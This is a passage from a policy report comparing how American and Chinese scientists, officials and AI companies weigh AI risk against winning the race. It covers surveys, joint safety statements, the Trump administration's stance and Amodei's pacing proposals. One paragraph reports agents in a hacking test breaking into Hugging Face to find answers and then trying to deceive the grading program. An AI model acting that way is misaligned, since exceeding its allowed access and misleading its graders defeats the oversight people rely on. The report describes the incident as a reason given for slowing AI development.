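| Importance of managing US–China competition, 0 to 3 (2019, average) | 2.26 (China) | 1.90 (US) |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar (2023, median) | 10% (Asia) | 5% (North America) |
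| Chance that human-level AI turns out extremely good (2023, median) | 15% (Asia) | 10% (North America) |
| Chance that it turns out bad on balance (2023, median) | 10% (Asia) | 15% (North America) |

Researchers educated in the United States and those educated in China showed no statistically significant difference on US–China competition, but they clearly differed on whom they trusted. The Chinese-educated group had more trust in China's government, military and technology companies, but also in Western companies, so loyalty to their home country alone doesn't explain the difference.

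Researchers with different backgrounds mostly agreed about weapons. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation did such work. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military a trust score of 0.7 out of 3, less than half the score the public gave it. A government that wants to win a military AI race may therefore meet more resistance from the people who build AI than from its voters.

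All of these comparisons describe scientists who grew up in China better than they describe scientists who work there. A researcher with a Chinese first degree may have lived in California for twenty years, and very few people in the 2019 survey did their research in China.

### What researchers worry about most

The largest recent survey reached more people in China but doesn't report their answers separately. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey from June and July 2024, which received usable answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. Of those who named their country, a quarter worked in the United States and 8 per cent, an estimated 300 people, worked in China. The questionnaire was only in English, and fewer than 8 per cent of the researchers invited completed it.

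Most respondents (54 per cent) saw more benefits than risks, while 33 per cent saw them as about equal and 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues compared them with the British public, 28 per cent of whom saw more risks.

The survey also included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence, and 0.2 per cent, or fewer than ten people, named geopolitical conflict. O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

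But asking for only one worry can make less likely dangers seem less important to respondents than they are. A researcher who believes there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction can still worry most about fraud or misinformation. Karanam, one of the survey's authors, points out that the 3 per cent excludes a larger group who worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately, at 4 per cent.

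About half of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable. Those who did were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Expecting powerful AI seems to lead some people to want it sooner and others to fear it, and a few may do both.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, twice the share among the public. They also cite Pew's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the American public but also wanted more regulation, as the public did. So we can't assume that an expert who is optimistic about AI opposes regulating it.

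Only one of the surveys O'Donovan and colleagues describe made researchers choose between racing towards AGI and being careful. Among 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 77 per cent gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly. The question didn't mention China. In the same survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so many may have felt that they gave up little by not pursuing it directly.

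In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, mostly from leading American AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers had looked for people who worked on the subject or had thought about it, and 157 of the 182 people they invited did not take part. The result therefore shows what some people close to the work feared, but it does not measure opinion across the profession.

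### Chinese scientists in public

Prominent Chinese scientists began to discuss extreme risks from AI around 2020, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Sheehan 2024). An early example was a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, the head of a major AI laboratory and the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. Gao and his co-authors argued that an AI system able to improve itself might far surpass human intelligence, and that the result would be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures.

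The most respected of these scientists is probably Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, during a long career in the United States. In October 2023, Yao and the technology-policy scholar Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". At a conference in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen, head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

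Gao's two positions are consistent. The 2021 paper described what would happen if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and in 2024 Gao was talking about when AGI might arrive. Many alarming quotations from both countries are conditional, like the 2021 paper's claim, so they are poor evidence of how likely the speaker thinks a disaster is. A scientist can sign a warning about superintelligence and still name misinformation as the greater worry in a survey.

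Scientists who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about slowing down. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mainly on Chinese-language sources, describes the views of three of them. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter but later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Zhou wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best safety research. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua thinks intelligence and control inherently conflict, because a machine that always obeys cannot be very intelligent. In 2022 he was already more concerned about deepfake fraud than about AI-made weapons.

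Zeng Yi has gone further than these three. He told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI. In February 2026 he discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a commentator from the *People's Daily*. The state newspaper China Daily ran excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline that continued "Better slow than sorry". The interview covered why safety should be the top priority. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own, but it gave an argument for going slower a large audience.

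### What scientists from both countries signed

The best-known joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists signed the first statement, in October 2023. Its signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed "red lines", limits on what an AI system may do, and the rapid shutdown of any system that crossed one.

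The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a stronger statement. It said that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and compared the cooperation it called for with the efforts that had helped avert nuclear war. One of its red lines was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Signatories included Yao and two other leading Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and Hongjiang Zhang, as well as Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed.

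These proposals were demanding, but none required signatories to choose between safety and national leadership. A scientist could accept every red line and still want China, or America, to be the first to develop AI up to those limits. Developers would have to spend more on safety, but if companies in both countries did so, neither country would fall behind the other.

Some of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that such limits could work. The researchers were split over red lines, partly because a precise limit may miss the danger while a vague one is hard to enforce. One researcher at a leading AI company expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Almost all of the researchers supported measures to make AI development more transparent, which would also help each country see what the other was doing.

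In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for public statements from the two countries, including the Dialogues. They found experts in both countries warning about AGI, systems that escape human control and AI that rapidly improves itself. They found concern about AI producing politically forbidden content only in the Chinese sources.

Wasil and Durgin acknowledged that they looked for statements recognising extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely these were. They were therefore bound to find concern in both countries if any existed, and they call the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk an "influential minority". They also included Bengio in the American selection because he testified to the US Senate, although he works in Montreal. The study is better evidence that specialists in the two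 countries understand each other's terms, as negotiators would need to, than that they worry equally.

### Security scholars

Scholars of war and diplomacy usually start from the rivalry between the two countries rather than from the technology. In June 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, five Chinese scholars set out their views in essays in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The essays come from the same Tsinghua centre that published Li Qiang's definition of loss of control.

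Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that treating AI only as a contest leaves too little room for managing dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao blames Washington for much of this, and says that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. That impression comes partly from unofficial talks between scholars. The centre has held 14 rounds of these talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. People who attend them probably favour cooperation more than colleagues who don't.

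Qi Haotian of Peking University is less hopeful. He expects neither country to make concessions on military AI, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security". He thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because both countries hope that AI will change the balance in their favour, not just protect what they have. He proposes a hotline for crises in which an AI system behaves strangely. Officials would use it only to find out whether the problem was real, faked or spreading, and would leave the question of blame until later.

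His colleagues' proposals are similarly modest. Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, but thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Dong Ting wants the two governments to have a few hours to check a suspicious video before either reacts. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai compares America's focus on building the strongest models with China's effort to spread AI through its economy, and finds that neither is simply the better route to AGI. Lu thinks the Chinese route is steadier, but is harder to coordinate and produces breakthroughs less predictably.

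None of the five asks China to slow its development of AI. Their centre does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, so its publications are unlikely to differ much from official policy. But Qi's claim that neither side will risk looking weak applies to Beijing as much as to Washington, so the essays are not simply a defence of the Chinese position.

American specialists disagree about whether China's experts take the risks seriously. Thomas Mahnken, of a Washington defence think tank, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about them. He was more concerned that such worries would keep America from moving fast enough. The essay on Huang, Zhou and Zhang cites his testimony as an example of a common mistake, and most of the speeches and articles it draws on were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. Mahnken could still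 be right on a narrower point, because a country can discuss the dangers at length and still build just as fast.

Sheehan takes the Chinese discussion seriously but thinks a binding agreement on the most advanced AI is unlikely. He notes that Chinese scholars and advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. He sees more hope in narrow technical exchanges, modelled on the American decision during the Cold War to share with the Soviet Union devices that prevent accidental nuclear explosions. He largely agrees with Sun and Qi on practical steps, though they disagree with many in Washington about who started the race.

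### The sceptics

Many researchers in both countries think talk of extinction is wrong or distracting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey of AI authors. He explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because he thought they assumed the outlook of people who already feared a catastrophe. If others like him also declined, the survey's estimates of risk are too high. The survey's lead author defends its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate its credibility.

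Some sceptics object more to what the debate leaves out than to the estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few technology leaders and famous scientists dominate the debate and draw attention away from harms that already affect people, such as fraud and misinformation. About 5 per cent of the researchers they surveyed named hype as their main worry. Sceptics told Field and colleagues that companies that need investors benefit when people believe their products could transform or end the world.

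Chinese scepticism often sounds more practical. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on Weibo, a social network, did not believe AI would soon improve itself explosively. The professor also said Chinese AI companies were interested in making money from applications, not in taking over the world. This is one person's impression, but it fits the student survey, in which only half thought AI would ever be more intelligent than people. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were the more doubtful of the two groups.

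Doubts about what AI will be able to do quickly become outdated, and most of these surveys are from 2024 or earlier. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that earlier arguments against rapid progress had turned out to be false. The sceptics' other arguments don't depend on slow progress. Present harms can deserve more attention even if AGI is near, and a more capable system isn't necessarily uncontrollable.

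### Who speaks, and what it costs

The scientists who sign international statements are not typical of their profession. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had written AI papers over about four years, while the first Dialogue had four Chinese signatories. Several of the best-known Chinese voices have also worked in the United States, Yao for thirty years and Zhou for over a decade. They may be more exposed to Western arguments about AI risk than colleagues who have worked only in China.

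Some speakers also have something to gain. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security technology. The essay on the three scientists describes it as plausible that some people talk about safety to join an international circle of far-sighted experts. It argues that the statements are unlikely to be mainly meant to mislead foreigners, since few foreigners would have read most of them.

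In the United States, how freely AI researchers can talk about an intelligence explosion depends on where they work. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that an academic who raises the possibility may be treated as a crackpot, and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. Managers inside the leading AI companies encourage such conversations, which may be one reason more than 1,100 AI company employees could sign the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. American academics who say nothing may therefore be more worried than they appear, and company staff may find it easier to express alarm than doubt.

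Chinese scientists face political as well as professional limits. They generally avoid contradicting the Party, but have considerable freedom on questions that its leaders have not settled. Since October 2023, when Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a general warning about losing control has been close to official language and probably carries little risk. By June 2026 even superintelligence was an acceptable academic subject. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence, has contributors from the state's social-science academy and its electronics standards institute.

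Calling for a slowdown is a harder test of what Chinese scientists can say publicly. Huang and Zeng signed the pause letter in 2023 and remained prominent afterwards, so the authorities seem to have tolerated it. But they were asking the whole world to pause, when American companies were ahead. A Chinese scientist who said that China should stop while America continued would be opposing a national goal, and none of the statements described here calls for that. American scientists who warn about AI also rarely ask their country to stop alone.

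For these reasons, the signatures are weak evidence of how many scientists in either country fear advanced AI. They are better evidence of who can get policymakers' attention. Sheehan points out that Chinese academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and often have more say in policy than their American counterparts. Some of the people behind these warnings also helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association. A few worried scientists with access to ministers could influence policy even if most of their colleagues and students disagreed with them.

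## American officials, legislators and AI companies

Nearly all powerful Americans want to keep China from leading in AI, but they disagree about whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead and whether slowing down would make anyone safer. The dispute divides the technology industry as well as the political parties.

### The case for speed

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* attributes the plan to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They described a race "to achieve global dominance" and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits. The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, repeats this argument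 almost word for word but replaces "military" with "security".

Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) called the plan a green light for industry to move as rapidly as it wants. The plan also has sections on evaluating the risks of the most capable models and investing in biosecurity. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, among the plan's priorities. But companies can still build as fast as they like while this research and testing goes on.

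The case for speed is strong if one accepts that somebody will build more advanced AI soon. If the United States slows down and China does not, the systems that worried Americans will still appear, perhaps a year later, and people in Beijing will decide what safeguards they need. Other countries may then build on Chinese models and adopt Chinese standards, and the American military may face an opponent with better AI. The United States would face the same danger as before with less power to reduce it. If it stays ahead, it can still slow down later, when it knows more about the risks.

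People who take those risks seriously make part of the same argument. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead over China because this would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

On this reasoning, a lead is valuable partly because the leader can use some of it to be more careful. Trump said in November that China was a year behind, so by his figure the United States could lose three months and still be nine months ahead. The argument therefore counts against a slowdown longer than the lead, but not against a short one or one that both countries observe.

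Trump also rejected working with China on AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters on 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, that he would "rather not integrate" with China because the United States was so far ahead. He compared warnings about AI with warnings about global warming, which he has long called a hoax, and said that people who wanted brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress.

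### Guardrails, but not second place

Trump has often said the government could set some rules for AI, while dismissing the dangers those rules would address. On 14 September he called Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and said the robots would not take over. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he added that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president, The Straits Times reported.

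Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each will also bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of making sure problems get fixed.

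Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it has no legal force. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement sets up no common auditor and no standard test, so a company could presumably choose an auditor and a test that suited it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI, which probably explains why Amodei and Huang could both sign even though they disagree about slowing down.

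On 3 November Trump's party lost both houses of Congress. Five days later, CBS News broadcast an interview in which Trump said he did not mind guardrails, but would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* took this as a sign that he was open to regulation, though it was unclear how much he had in mind. He also wrongly claimed that China had no guardrails; the Chinese government has its own AI rules.

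His interviewer, Ross Douthat, tried to find out why the warnings didn't frighten him. In the exchange quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), Trump first said that racing China made the risk worth taking. When Douthat asked whether he thought the risk was not real, Trump replied that it was "not nearly as real" as people say. A president who accepts a serious risk because of the race should welcome a reliable deal to end the race, but one who thinks the risk is small has little to gain from such a deal. Trump's refusal to cooperate while ahead fits the latter view better.

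Trump also told Douthat how he manages the risk. He said that after somebody reported that the head of a big AI company was "doing something bad with AI", the Justice Department called the executive and told them to get ready for jail. Trump did not name the executive, and nobody outside the government can check the story, but it suggests that he prefers personal pressure to written rules. Companies can't easily plan around such pressure, and the next president may not keep it up.

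Trump has mostly acted to remove written rules on AI. The order he signed in December 2025 instructs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, such as California's, in court and asks Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier remarks in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that the president is only comfortable with guardrails that have not been written yet.

### Sacks's case against regulation

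Sacks made a more detailed argument than Trump's. On 13 September, according to The Straits Times, he wrote that he supported companies' decision to be responsible and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he said they should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. He also thought they had selfish reasons for caution, because they could face enormous compensation claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

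A company that fears lawsuits may test its models even if no regulator requires it. But the threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic or a prolonged failure of the internet. A company that delays its work also bears all the losses from the delay while its competitors carry on.

The administration rejects restraint by the United States alone because China would take advantage, yet Sacks recommends restraint by one company at a time, although OpenAI or Google could take advantage of a pause at Anthropic. The case for rules is stronger at home because Congress can bind every American company at once, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. Sacks could reply that American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones by competing with each other, so the United States would lose its lead if a rule slowed them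 all, but that depends on how long the delay would be.

### Congress before and after the midterms

Some members of Congress reject the race. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar describes such AI as "too powerful for humans to control". On that view, China's progress gives Americans no reason to hurry, but an American ban alone would not prevent China from building such a system and endangering everybody.

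House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposed an emergency session on AI in September, but the Associated Press reported that he accepted the need for "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away". MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) reports that he wanted meetings with the companies instead of a moratorium. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a meeting of his members at which action on AI would be a priority.

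Johnson and Casar both want AI to remain under human control. Johnson seems to think modest safeguards can achieve this while American companies keep their lead, but Casar thinks nothing will keep AI under control beyond some level of capability. They disagree more about whether the winner of the race could control its AI than about how much winning matters.

Johnson's Republicans lost the midterms, so from January 2027 Democrats will decide which AI bills come to a vote and will be able to call officials and company leaders to testify. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) describes an "extraordinary midterm repudiation", in which Republicans also lost statewide offices in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina. To override a veto by Trump, Democrats would need two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans.

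AI ranked behind inflation and the economy in pre-election polls, so the result does not show that people voted to slow AI down. However, Trump told Douthat that he would work with Democrats on AI safety, and the signatories of the White House accord accepted that its steps might one day become law. A bill requiring outside audits therefore looks easier to pass than one limiting the speed of development. An audit bill would not satisfy Casar or anyone who thinks the companies are going too fast to be safe even with good auditors.

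### The call from inside the companies

The campaign for a slowdown began with employees. In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

Fist, Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, answered the letter with qualified support. They found good evidence that AI research was becoming automated, but were less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They proposed that the government first define the point at which automated research becomes a severe risk. A company that passed that point should have incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work,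 or to spreading existing AI faster. They also made it a condition that no policy systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries.

Amodei gave the campaign its most detailed programme. He opposed a pause in 2023, and now says researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He did recommend government testing to the Senate that year. By June 2026 he wanted an agency with the power to block dangerous models, modelled on the American aviation regulator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Before that, Anthropic had mostly asked for laws requiring companies to disclose what they were doing.

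In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for some of the answers. They then tried to deceive the program that marked the test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

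Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The companies would need the government's help to make such an agreement, since some forms of it could be illegal. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI became dangerously capable.

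Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement, though it is less clear how much of the plan they accepted. Common Dreams judged Amodei's later proposals more detailed and more explicit about limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though it may have trained them before the September essay.

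On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build its successor. The same evening, Casar called for a ban instead.

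Anthropic has taken some of these steps by itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Anthropic's shorter wait is understandable if waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage, and it gives a rough idea of how much caution a leading company will exercise without a guarantee that others will do the same.

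### China as a reason for rules and against them

Amodei uses the competition with China both to reject a pause and to support a slowdown. In the November essay he calls stopping AI development undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead. In September he also backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also wanted better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

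The parts of the plan are compatible, because export controls and better security are meant to lengthen the American lead, and slower development would use up some of it. If Chinese companies advance partly by distilling American models, slower progress in America would also slow them down. But Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and a 90-day wait is half of a six-month lead. The loss would be smaller than that, because engineers could keep working with older models during the wait, but the wait would apply again to each new generation of models.

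Amodei and Trump agree that the United States must stay ahead of China but disagree about speed. Trump wants to protect the lead by never easing off, while Amodei thinks it gives the country time to slow down. They also differ on talks with China. Amodei wants Washington to seek to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping the export controls, and he welcomed the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September. Critics doubt that Beijing will negotiate with people who describe a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

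Nvidia has used the race to argue the opposite. The White House opened its collection of praise for the Action Plan, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), with Huang's remark that America's unique advantage was Trump himself. The collection would not have included companies that objected to the plan, so we can't judge the whole industry's view from it. But the trade association TechNet also cited China that year in its campaign for lighter rules.

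A company's view of the race often matches its commercial interests. Nvidia profits when many companies build data centres quickly, and export controls limit its sales in China. Anthropic sells access to its models, so restrictions on chip exports to China hold back some of its competitors. Neither company is necessarily insincere, since Amodei worked on AI risks before founding Anthropic and Huang may believe that the risks are overblown. But a legislator who hears a company appeal to the national interest should ask how the proposed rule would affect that company's sales.

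### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics of Amodei's plan accuse Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. Sacks made the charge in September. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules, and that Anthropic and other established firms would share the market. It also questions the evaluators' independence, pointing out that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

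Trump's objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, the companies are not seeking them for profit. Sacks's account at least explains why a chief executive might ask for regulation.

Anthropic's June framework is some evidence against the charge as it applies to small companies. The Decoder reports that the rules would cover only developers whose largest models take more than 10^25 calculations to train, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An ordinary startup would meet none of these thresholds. But a startup that grew into a serious competitor would come under the rules just as it began to threaten Anthropic, and would have less experience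 than Anthropic in complying with them.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the narrow scope. Freedom Bunker quotes him arguing that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules. He also asks who would restrain the officials with power to shut a model down. This second worry applies to any strong regulator, and Trump's story about threatening a company head with jail suggests that it is not far-fetched.

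People who want more regulation suspect Anthropic too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's way of setting a good example on safety is to race to superintelligence, which induces others to race. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being in front gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

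Whether the rules would benefit Anthropic is a separate question from whether they would make AI safer, since a sensible law may also benefit a leading company. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for Congress to decide who counts as an independent evaluator and to require companies to disclose any stake they have in that decision. That charge has no bearing on whether companies should wait 60 days before using a new model to work on the next one.

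### What local officials told researchers

Surveys can show what politicians think when they know they won't be quoted, but the best available one covers local politicians, who have little influence over the AI race. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports the responses of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds.

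| What local officials thought | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The same: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points in a year. The surge of public attention after ChatGPT's release is a likely cause, but Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms and benefits, but differed more over which policies would help. Across both surveys, 72 per cent of respondents thought that rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would be good for the country.

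The officials were least sure about foreign affairs. About a quarter answered "don't know" when Hatz and colleagues asked how AI would affect international conflict and the chance of a war between great powers. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs. Most (62 per cent) expected AI to be good for American innovation, but the published findings do not include a choice between staying ahead of China and being careful. The findings also predate DeepSeek's success and Trump's return to office, so they are better evidence of how fast politicians can change their minds than of what they think in late 2026.

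The officials who matter most for the race work in Congress, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House. Public statements can't show how many of them would accept a three-month delay, or would slow down if inspectors could confirm that China had done the same. They also don't show why a member of Congress opposes a slowdown. One member may fear China, and might be persuaded by a verified agreement with Beijing. Another may doubt that AI is dangerous, and might be persuaded by a serious accident. A third may not want to contradict the president, and might answer differently in a confidential questionnaire.

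## The Chinese leadership, ministries and AI companies

China's leaders want their country to lead in AI and want AI to stay under control, and they present the two aims as a single policy. Nobody seems to have published an opinion survey of senior Chinese officials, so outsiders have to infer from speeches, plans, rules and conduct how those officials would choose between the aims. The speeches and plans are hard to interpret because one of their most important words has two meanings.

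### Development and security

American politicians argue about whether safety rules would slow AI down, but Chinese officials seldom admit in public that safety and development could conflict. They pair "development" with "security" and describe each as helping the other. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and China's top intelligence official, used a version of this formula in a September 2026 article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. He called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

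Under this formula, officials should develop AI as fast as they can without letting security fall below some minimum. The formula does not specify the minimum, and officials have moved it before. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the first draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI was more restrictive than the final version, which called for equal emphasis on development and security. The paper links the change to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

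So Chinese officials do trade off development against security. Premier Li Qiang came close to saying so in July 2025, when he said that how to balance the two urgently needed "further consensus from the entire society", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the name of Chen's ministry and in the Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in international discussions of AI risk. Translators have to choose one meaning, and their choice can make the same sentence seem to be about espionage or about losing control of AI.

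In April 2025, Xi called on the Politburo for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", according to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET. He also said officials should ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", where "safety" translates *anquan*.

An internet censor could take this as an order to watch for AI-written political rumours and delete them quickly. That reading has a precedent in the 2023 rules, which required companies to carry out *anquan* assessments. Singer and colleagues say these were mainly meant to keep out politically sensitive content. An official responsible for data might think of leaks and foreign suppliers. Earlier in the same remarks, Xi asked for an "autonomously controllable" system of chips and software, meaning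 one that does not depend on foreigners. A scientist who fears loss of control could read it as a plan for detecting dangerous abilities and shutting down a system that people can no longer control.

The passage fits all of these readings, and later statements point in different directions. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan repeats the words about monitoring, warning and emergency response. But the plan's only specific examples of risk are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, published by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

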